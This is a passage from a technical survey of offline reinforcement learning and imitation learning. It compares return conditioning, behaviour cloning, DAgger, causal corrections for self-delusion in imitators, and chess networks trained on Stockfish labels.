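where β is the policy that produced the data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities, for returns that vary continuously.

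Asking for 6 would fix the example, but the user would have to know that 6 is the right number. In other problems, no number works. In a case adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, action 1 gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the data, while action 2 gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the rest. When the requested return is 1, the predictor gives each action a probability of one half, because action 1 is nine times as likely to succeed but appears one ninth as often. The agent therefore averages 0.5, when always choosing action 1 would average 0.9. Requesting 0, the only other return in the data, leads to action 2 almost every time.

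More data cannot help, because the predictor already predicts the data correctly. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 random choices among a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles with lower average returns. Even with the target return that worked best, it averaged −0.02, while CQL achieved the best possible average of 1. They point out that most offline benchmarks, including Atari and the simulated robots, hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so.

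### Conditioning on an average instead

Paster and colleagues proved when an agent can reliably reach the outcome it is asked for. Given the past states and actions, learning that the outcome occurred must not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The gamble fails this test because it wins with probability 0.4 overall, but with probability 1 among gambles with a return of 10.

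Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average that does not depend on luck:

1. One network assigns every trajectory to a cluster, while another tries to predict the environment's next state with the help of the cluster label. Training adjusts the labels to make them useless for that prediction but informative about the agent's actions. Without the requirement about actions, all trajectories could end up in one cluster.
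2. A further model learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The return-conditioned predictor trains on these averages.

In the gamble, the clusters would separate the two actions and assign them returns of 4 and 6. A request for 6 then produces "safe", and no trajectory is labelled with a return of 10.

ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and CQL scored 0.61. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, ESPER scored 0.81, CQL 0.70 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. The Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four is unclear, because it is 0.8 in the results table but never above 0.2 according to the text. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment and that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

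The label of 4 is the average return from gambling, which a value predictor also learns. ESPER thus avoids the mistake by reintroducing an expectation over the environment's randomness. In 2019, Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected returns for such environments.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

Return conditioning can also miss the best plan even when nothing is random. In the problem with states A and B, "take" in A gives a reward of 1, "collect" in B gives 2, and "leave" gives nothing. Suppose the recorded travellers who started in A either took the 1 or waited and then left, while those who started in B always collected.

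Q-learning solves this. It learns from the travellers who started in B that "collect" is worth 2. The target for "wait" uses the best value in B, regardless of which traveller's data it came from, so with a discount factor of 0.9 "wait" is worth 1.8. The greedy agent waits and then collects, although no recorded traveller did both.

No requested return reliably gets a good result from a return-conditioned agent that starts in A. It takes if the user asks for 1, and waits and then leaves if the user asks for 0. No recorded trip from A earned 2, so what the agent does when asked for 2 depends on how the network generalises. The user could ask for 0 in A and switch to 2 in B, which would work for a predictor that receives only the current state. This may not work for the Decision Transformer, because it also receives the history, and every recorded trip that waited in A went on to leave B.

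Researchers call this kind of combination *trajectory stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it with a point that moves around a wall towards a goal. Some recorded trajectories led from the start to a middle region, and others from near that region to the goal. A small network of the kind used in *RvS* did almost as well as value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the team added trajectories that went the wrong way from the start, the small network failed too. It had succeeded before by following the usual recorded behaviour, with little help from the requested return.

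### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to the best policy under three conditions:

- From every starting state, the data reach the requested return with probability at least α.
- At every step, the environment departs from a fixed, deterministic rule with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
- The request falls by exactly the reward received after each step.

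If an episode lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, some choice of request keeps the shortfall from the best expected return within

ε(1/α + 3)H²

With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the limit is 1.3 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01, it is 13, which is more than the possible 10 and so guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the policy is optimal if the user asks for the best possible return and the data contain it. A nearly deterministic environment is not enough, as the gamble that wins once in a thousand tries shows. Its ε is 0.001, but only 0.0005 of the data has a return of 10, so α is 0.0005 and ε/α is 2.

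This bound assumes a perfect predictor. An imperfect one adds a loss of at most (C/α)H²√(2L). Here L is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true conditional action probabilities and the predicted ones, and the ideal return-conditioned policy visits any state at most C times as often as it appears in the data. With C = 2, α = 0.1 and H = 10, L must be at most about 10⁻⁷ to guarantee an added loss below 1.

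The coverage condition can be very hard to meet even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task whose first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, each success gives a reward of 1, and the recorded agent succeeded one time in ten. On the worse branch, each success gives ½, and the agent succeeded half the time. By their calculation, a return of 3 has a relative probability of 1/1,000 on the better branch, where it takes three successes, and 1/64 on the worse one, where it takes six. A predictor conditioned on a return of 3 therefore gives the worse branch about 16 times the probability of the better one. Only a requested return above H/2, where H is the horizon, rules out the worse branch, and with H = 20 fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion has a return that high. A value-based method instead needs examples of the individual steps, which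 are common.

### Retraining on the agent's own episodes

If good trajectories are rare, the agent could produce more of them and train again. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can help in a three-round game where the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. Starting with a heart earns a reward of 1 with probability ½, whatever follows. All other sequences earn 0.

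Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A predictor asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time and wins two games in three. When it does start with a diamond, it always plays two more diamonds and wins. It still starts with a diamond too rarely, because its first choice is based on how often the random players won after a diamond, and they played worse from there than it does.

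Retraining corrects this. Once the agent always wins after a first diamond, each round of training doubles the odds of starting with one, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy when the only outcomes are success and failure. They also find that it corrects a separate fault, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about things it cannot observe. Retraining would not help the agent conditioned on a return of 10 in the gamble, because that agent would only add more gambles to the data.

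Upside-down reinforcement learning repeats this cycle for many commands at once. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens over many rounds, treating the Decision Transformer as roughly a single round. It proves that the policies converge to optimal ones in deterministic environments. If the environment becomes slightly random, behaviour stays near-optimal for commands that the deterministic version can fulfil. Without extra randomness in the policy, the proof for unlimited rounds covers only special cases, such as tasks with a unique optimal policy.

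In environments that are already random, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make the success rate jump. Štrupl and others had earlier shown that further rounds in such environments need not improve the policy or lead to an optimal one.

Mixing a small share of uniformly random actions into each new policy makes the analysis work for every task. But if that share is 0.1 and one of four actions is best, the agent chooses the best action at most 92.5% of the time. A smaller share reduces this loss, but the guarantee then holds only in environments closer to deterministic. All these results assume finite environments, unlimited data and a predictor that can represent any policy, so we can infer little from them about the errors of a real network.

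### Which data favour which method

Comparisons on real datasets mostly match the theory. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did far better at getting a simulated ant through a maze when the training recordings were varied but none solved the maze on its own. The Decision Transformer did better with 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, because the demonstrations were good but covered few states. Value-based methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert demonstrations.

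Frequent rewards tend to help value-based methods, though not everywhere. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, report that a 2024 study by Bhargava and others found CQL better for simulated walking robots and the Decision Transformer better for robot arms. CQL's caution appeared to cause unnecessary stops for emergency vehicles at congested junctions in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which trained several methods on the same traffic-signal records.

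Return conditioning has an advantage over CQL when rewards come late, but a much simpler method may match it. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, conditioning on a return of 1 gives the distribution of actions in the successful trajectories. Training a model to predict actions from only those trajectories gives the same distribution, without returns in the input. Omori and colleagues tested this method, *filtered behaviour cloning*, with a small network. When the rewards were not just 0 or 1, they kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns.

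| Data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, all reward at the end (average score) | 78.2 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, reward only for success (success rate) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Filtered cloning scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine walking datasets, but most of the differences were within the spread between training runs. Filtered cloning also trained about three times faster and had half as many parameters.

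Filtering works less well when data are scarce, because it discards most of the data, including low-return trajectories that still contain information about the task. On the 1% Atari sample, Chen and colleagues tried cloning the best 10%, 25% and 40% of the data. The highest of the three scores in Breakout was 108.2, compared with 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. In Omori and colleagues' walking tasks, training the Decision Transformer only on the best trajectories lowered its average from 75.4 to 72.9, although that difference is within the spread.

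## Behaviour cloning, or acting by predicting an expert

Filtered cloning uses rewards only to decide which trajectories to keep. If a good expert produced all of them, the filter is unnecessary and training needs no rewards. This is *behaviour cloning*, ordinary supervised learning on the expert's actions. The labels stay fixed during training, so there is no bootstrapping. The model never ranks actions by value, so it cannot overestimate an action's value.

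Behaviour cloning suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe with a reward, such as grasping an object. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list uses in self-driving cars from 1988 onwards, in helicopter flight and in games. They also note that imitation makes training more stable by removing the need for exploration.

In the problem with states A and B, an expert who always waits and then collects earns 1.8. A clone that learns both choices earns the same, although its data contains no rewards. But if the reward for "collect" falls from 2 to 1, the clone will keep waiting forever, whereas the Q-learner eventually switched to "take". A clone will also copy a poor expert as readily as a good one, although imitators sometimes outperform the experts they copy.

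### Compounding errors

Suppose a clone picks a wrong action 1% of the time in the states that the expert visits. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An error may lead to a state that appears in no demonstration, where the 1% error rate no longer applies. The clone's own actions have then caused *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the clone meets when it acts.

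Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's average error rate in the expert's states. The bound then takes three steps to derive:

1. Until its first error, the clone visits the same states as the expert, so ε measures its chances of a first error correctly.
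2. Adding up the chances for the single steps, the probability of any error during the task is at most Tε.
3. After an error, the clone may pay the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, which comes to at most T.

The clone's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 1, and doubling the length of the task raises it to 4. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

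Some problems reach this limit. Suppose the clone can only go wrong on the first step, with probability Tε, and that an error there ruins the rest of the task. Its average error rate over T steps is ε, and its expected loss is Tε × T. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of error at each step and can't recover, it loses on average about 37 steps in a 100-step task and about half a step in a 10-step task.

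The same thing can happen in plain sequence prediction. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example from Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes one mistake on average in a sequence of 100 items, but about 29 when it has to use its own previous output.

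### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart by copying a human player on a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Training on more laps did not reduce falls, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data never showed Mario right next to one.

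Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing labels:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

At the end, the user keeps the policy that performs best on validation data. DAgger still trains a predictor of the expert's actions and never uses a reward, but the learner's behaviour now determines which states the expert labels.

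A different quantity governs the loss in this case. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now replace the expert with the learner one step at a time. Handing over one more step makes a difference only if the learner's action there differs from the expert's. This happens with an average probability ε, measured this time in the *learner's* states, and it adds at most u. All T handovers together add at most

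uTε

If the expert can undo any mistake with a loss of 3, then with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 3 instead of 100. In Jensen's grid world, by contrast, a single step off the cliff ruins the trip. Where u is as large as T, the bound is quadratic in T again, because the expert has no recovery to demonstrate.

The two error rates are also measured on different states. A policy trained by DAgger has to fit the states from every round, including early rounds when the learner acted poorly, and a simple model may fit these less well than it would fit the expert's states alone. The guarantee also requires a strongly convex training loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

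In the kart game, DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., it covered about 3,000 units per stage after 20 rounds, out of around 4,200 to 4,300 in a full stage. DAgger's gain over cloning was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the model read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input, so errors are unlikely to compound.

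This method requires an expert who remains available to label thousands of unfamiliar states. That is easy to arrange when the expert is a planning program, and much harder when it is a surgeon or a driver.

### How much data a long task needs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations a clone needs can grow far more slowly than the bound suggests.

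An average error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. A clone that errs on 1% of steps in 100-step trajectories may make one mistake in every trajectory, or it may get one trajectory in 100 entirely wrong and the rest entirely right. It departs from the expert in every trajectory in the first case, but in only 1% of them in the second. How much reward the clone loses relative to the expert depends on how likely it is to depart at all, because a clone that never departs gets the same reward as the expert.

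Minimising the usual training loss, log loss, helps control the chance that the clone ever departs from the expert. The product of the probabilities the clone gives to the expert's actions is its probability of making all the same choices, and the log losses add up to the negative logarithm of that product. So if the expert is deterministic and the total log loss over a trajectory averages L, the clone makes every one of the expert's choices with probability at least e^(−L). If the clone gives probability 0.99 to each of 100 expert actions, L is about 1.005 and e^(−L) is about 0.37, which leaves the same 63% chance of an error as before, so errors still compound when the accuracy per step is fixed.

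What improves is the estimate of the data required. A candidate policy that departs from the expert in 1% of trajectories will contradict about one demonstration in 100, however long the demonstrations are. The number needed to rule it out therefore does not depend on their length. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's shortfall in expected total reward is at most

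8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 15% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R itself grows with the length, so the shortfall grows linearly. That is the rate which theorists had previously attributed to DAgger's interactive help.

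This result assumes that one of the candidate policies is the expert's, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a neural network normally does, and that the expert is deterministic. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon and the quadratic rate returns. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the worst-case shortfall with rewards at every step is proportional to the horizon divided by √n, so the number of demonstrations needed to keep it constant again grows with the square of the horizon. The shortfall is smaller when the expert's random choices have little effect on the return.

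Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction brings no general improvement under these conditions. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which every single mistake is cheap to repair, and yet no method can beat the linear rate, even if it may question the expert at will. They do find special cases where interaction helps a great deal:

- The expert's first action may follow a complicated random pattern that has little bearing on the result. A clone has to learn the pattern, whereas a DAgger learner can ignore it and learn the simple correction at the second step.
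- Some state that the expert never enters may reveal which policy the expert follows. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few episodes, but ordinary DAgger does not look for such states.

Their experiments varied the length of the task while keeping the maximum reward fixed, and gave the clone the same network design as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow in a task where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Longer sequences required a more complex expert network, so log |Π| grew too.

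This may explain why cloning did so badly in the kart and in Super Mario Bros., where both learners were linear models that probably could not represent their experts. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at a fixed rate per step, the loss from cloning by counting errors can again grow as the horizon times R. Large datasets do not remove this difficulty, which may also be why cloning failed with the eight cubes in Park and colleagues' 2025 robot tests.

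### When the expert knows more than the model

A clone can also fail without making any prediction errors. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a frog and the other a prize, which is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

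As a predictor, the model is perfect. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once it has seen the expert open box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

When the model acts, it picks a box at random by sampling from its own prediction. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it again predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is one half. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice is not evidence of where the prize is, because it did not depend on the prize's location.

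Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion* and resolve it with the *do-operator* from causal theory. The notation do(a) means that something outside the recorded process fixed the action a, without access to the facts the expert relied on. The factor for the expert's choice then drops out of Bayes' rule, so P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) remains ½. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, because that depends on where the prize is.

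With repeated choices, the mistake affects behaviour as well as forecasts. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts by giving every machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

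If the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, the odds of machine 3 against any other machine rise by a factor of 6, since the expert is six times as likely to play a machine when it is the best one. Failing to win lowers the odds by a factor of 3, so the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. Each further play of machine 3 raises the odds again, whatever the result. If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, only the failure counts as evidence, and the probability falls to 8%.

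Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The imitator that used its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions had largely settled on the best machine by the end of all three. Six runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the difference. The second method amounts to *Thompson sampling*, an established exploration strategy in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

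In a language model, the words already written serve as past actions. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next words from text that includes this name. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the name was right, so the model is likely to continue as if the guess were correct. If its output later enters a training set as though it were human text, retraining reinforces the error, according to Ortega and colleagues.

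In some uses, though, a model should not discard all evidence from its own actions. If a model that imitates many people says its name is Anna, it should give the same name when asked again. To do this, it has to treat its first answer as evidence about whom it is imitating, but it still should not treat that answer as evidence about the outside world.

A larger model or more demonstrations will not correct the delusion, because the model already predicts the expert correctly. Foster and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that the expert's choice depends only on a state the learner also observes. The damage is small when the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact, for example if the frog croaked inside its box.

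Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call *counterfactual teaching*. The model chooses an action and sees its real consequences. An expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes unnecessary as the clone approaches perfect accuracy, whereas here even a perfect clone needs the expert's answers.

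Recorded demonstrations cannot supply these answers. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action does not work either, because the prize may have been in a different place in that recording. We must therefore assume something about what the expert knew, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to build such an assumption into training.

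### Training on the model's own behaviour

Another correction doesn't need the expert. If the box-opening model acts many times and then trains on the results, half of its choices of box 1 will have led to a frog, so it learns that its own choice doesn't predict what the box contains. Douglas and colleagues show that this correction works whenever the hidden fact is drawn independently of the model's actions.

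One test used a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code stayed the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that were wrong. A small transformer learned the fixed part, but it also learned that the lock opens once someone has flipped the last switches, because it always opened for the experts.

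The model then trained on its own attempts, with the unsuccessful ones labelled as failures.

| Model | Gap between predicted and true chance of opening | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own attempts | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained without experts | not measured | 0.05% |

The gap, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrank to about an eighth of its original size, but the success rate hardly changed. Training the model on its own attempts corrected its confidence but didn't provide the missing digits. The last row shows how much the demonstrations still helped.

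Douglas and colleagues compare this delusion with a second failure, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the hidden fact is who will make the later moves. This second failure made the predictor too cautious about the diamond in the card game described earlier. It appears only when the user conditions the predictor on success, so plain cloning does not have it.

They tested this failure in noughts and crosses. They trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, then asked it to win against a random opponent. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, it scored 0.71 when it moved first. After training on 10,000 of its own games it scored 0.82, and after another round 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the additional games.

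The measured incoherence did not fall steadily as play improved. It went from 4.5 to 4.0 and then to 4.6 for the first player. The paper's theorem guarantees a decrease only in the limit of many rounds, so this result does not contradict it, but the experiment gives little evidence that greater coherence caused the better play. Both experiments also used labels for success and failure. Such a label is a reward of 1 or 0, so a clone corrected this way no longer learns from the expert's actions alone.

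### When exact imitation is impossible

All these results depend on the assumption that the clone could do what the expert does if it predicted correctly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drops this assumption in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay on machines that predict what their user would do and then do it. Such machines are attractive because they should never do anything the user would not do. Christiano argues that this no longer holds when the machine and the user have different abilities.

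In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. Which behaviour is the better imitation depends on how one measures the error:

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
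|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0% |
| Accuracy of an ideal judge who has to tell them apart | 97.5% | 100% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's | 3.0 | infinite |
| Difference in the share of successful trials | 95 points | 5 points |

On each of the first three measures, the imitator with the best score fails at the task every time. The last measure gives the best score to the behaviour the user wants, but only because someone decided that success matters and speed does not. That decision adds information about the purpose of the task, which a reward normally supplies.

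One reply is that approximate Bayesian prediction already defines the target. A predictor that starts with many hypotheses about the person and updates their weights by Bayes' rule will approach the person's true action probabilities, and will learn as much of the person's behaviour as it is able to. On this view, a failure like the robot's comes from too few examples or a bad approximation. Getting the machine to find its own, better way of stacking blocks is a separate goal, which requires a safe and generally capable agent.

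Expected information gain can also determine when such a predictor should act and when it should hand over to the person. Let g be the information the predictor expects to gain from seeing the person's next action, and w the weight it currently gives to the true hypothesis. The divergence between the person's action probabilities and the predicted ones is at most g/w. With g = 0.001 and w = 0.1, it is at most 0.01. A machine that hands over whenever g exceeds a threshold therefore imitates the person closely in all other situations, provided that the true hypothesis is among its candidates, which is the grain-of-truth assumption that AIQI also needs.

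This answers Christiano where the machine is limited by how well it predicts, but it does not help the robot, which cannot stack blocks in three seconds even if it predicts the person perfectly. How error is measured matters again when the predictor has only imperfect hypotheses to choose from. Foster and colleagues found that the loss does not grow with the horizon if the best available policy is close to the expert under a strict measure that compares whole trajectories, but can grow if the policy is close only in average error per step.

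Christiano also considers the objection that a person may have information the machine lacks. He expects this not to be a problem, since the machine can predict the person's behaviour from its own sensor data. The box example from Ortega and colleagues suggests that this is too optimistic when the machine has to take several actions in a row.

He concludes that it is sensible to fall back on maximisation, for instance by training the machine to score highly with someone who rates how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. That gives up part of the appeal of imitation, so in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* he proposes that the person should adapt as well. The person always completes the task but tries to look like the machine, the machine is trained to look like the person, and a second program learns to tell them apart. In the block example, the person would slow down to ten seconds,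 so the machine could imitate them accurately by stacking slowly. The method can teach only what both can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine does not learn to move at all.

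## Chess networks trained to copy a search engine

The expert that a model copies can also be a program. A chess engine *searches*, meaning it examines many possible sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. It can label as many positions as its user has time for, and can score every legal move as well as identify the best one. One engine can therefore supply action values, position values and expert actions for the same games, so researchers can compare the three as training targets.

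Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and labelled the positions with Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time. The dataset, *ChessBench*, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scored moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each scored move, which adds up to about 24 years of computing on a single processor.

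Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The team converted a score of c into a win percentage:

100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 97.5%. A forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. These percentages stand in for optimal action values, which a Q-learner has to estimate by bootstrapping. The engine's search already accounts for later moves, so the network only has to fit fixed numbers.

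### From a prediction to a move

A network trained on action values takes a position and one legal move, and predicts the win percentage after that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted win percentage.

A network trained on state values receives only a position and predicts the win percentage for the side to move. To choose a move, the program tries each legal move on a copy of the board and runs the network on the resulting position. The prediction is then the opponent's win percentage, so the program picks the move with the lowest prediction.

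The third network is a behaviour clone. It assigns a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that can occur in chess, and the program plays the most probable legal move.

Suppose Stockfish estimates a 70% chance of winning after one move and 55% after the only alternative. The action-value network trains on both percentages, and the state-value network trains on the value of the position. The behavioural-cloning network trains only on which move is better, so its label would be the same if the alternative were rated 69% or 0%.

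Both value networks treat prediction as a choice among equal bins and use the classification loss that Farebrother and colleagues recommended. The largest models use 128 bins.

The action-value data cover every legal move in each recorded position, including blunders that nobody made in the games. This avoids the errors that missing actions can cause in offline Q-learning, although the positions still come from games between people.

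New games soon reach positions that aren't in the training data, so memory alone cannot explain good play. About 15% of the positions in the test games also occurred in training, mostly from the opening, as did only 1.3% of the test puzzles' starting positions. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates from the training data, so a popular opening position counted no more than a rare endgame. When they restored the natural frequencies, a small network's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, probably because the training positions were less varied.

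### The three targets compared

The main comparison used networks with 9 million parameters and labels from one million games. A puzzle is a position with one clearly winning line, and a network solves it only by finding every move of that line. The last two columns give Elo ratings from matches between the three networks, with the clone set to 0. A lead of 250 Elo points predicts a score of about 81%, counting a draw as half a win.

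| Target | Puzzles solved | Engine's best move chosen | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The same games gave the action-value network about 1.6 billion labels, one for every legal move in each position, and the other two networks about 55 million. For the last column, each network trained on 40 million labels, and the lead of action values over state values disappeared. The remaining 12-point difference is smaller than the error of about 22 points on each rating. Action values therefore seem to do better because each game yields more labels.

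The clone remained about 250 points behind both value networks, even though each of its labels took about 30 times as much engine computation as a state value. Stockfish had to score every legal move to find the best one, but the label records only that move and not the scores. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

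The clone chose the engine's best move almost as often as the state-value network did, yet it solved far fewer puzzles. One likely reason is that its labels give only the best move, not how much better that move is than the others. In many positions the best two moves are nearly equal and missing the first does little harm, but in a puzzle only one move wins. The value labels reflect this difference.

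Networks trained on self-play follow the same order. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on it, each have a *policy* output that gives probabilities for moves and a *value* output that predicts the result. Ruoss and colleagues tested each output alone as a way to choose moves. Leela's value output reached a tournament rating of 2418 and solved 95.9% of the puzzles, compared with 2292 and 88.6% for its policy output. AlphaZero's value output reached 1992 and 82.0%, compared with 1777 and 56.1% for its policy output. Choosing by value has an extra advantage here because the program examines every position one move ahead, a very short search that takes about 30 evaluations where the policy uses one.

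Giving Stockfish more time to produce the training labels did not improve the small network. The network solved 84.0% of the puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% when it had half a second. Performance was evidently limited by how well the network could fit the labels or generalise from them, rather than by the quality of the labels.

### The largest network against people and programs

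The largest network had 270 million parameters and predicted action values. In blitz chess, where each player has only a few minutes, it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 games against people. Its rating against bots, the other programs on the site, was 2299. The engine that labelled its data, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2713 against bots.

The network's rating of 2895 and the labelling engine's 2713 come from games against different opponents, so they don't show that the network is stronger. In a tournament where all the programs played each other, the network rated 2299 and the engine 2711, which implies that the network would score about 9% against the engine. The network was much faster, however, taking 57 milliseconds per position instead of about 1.5 seconds.

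The team offers three possible explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between people and bots:

- People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game.
- Few people on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots punish more reliably.

Strong players who studied its games found support for the third explanation. They described an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices and moves that gave the opponent difficult problems even when better moves were available. When it lost to a bot, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In one game its bishop captured a pawn on the edge of the board, and the reply trapped the bishop.

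Ruoss and colleagues called the result against people "grandmaster level". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the phrase because they think it "outruns the evidence". They point out that online ratings are much higher than in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where a game can last for hours. The only result they found outside online blitz was a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Longer games would be a harder test because a person can use the extra time to calculate, and a network that evaluates each move once cannot.

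Later tests also rank the networks differently. *CHSM8* (2026) rated them in matches against a version of Stockfish limited to a strength of 2000. The networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters scored 2403, 2584 and 2505. The middle one rated above the largest, although the original tournament had placed it 40 points below. The smallest was the weakest in both tests, but it is uncertain whether doubling the size from 136 million parameters helps.

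Puzzle scores are an imperfect measure of playing strength. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero's 95.6% with search, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. The 9-million-parameter version had also adapted to the kind of position it trained on. Its rating against bots was 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

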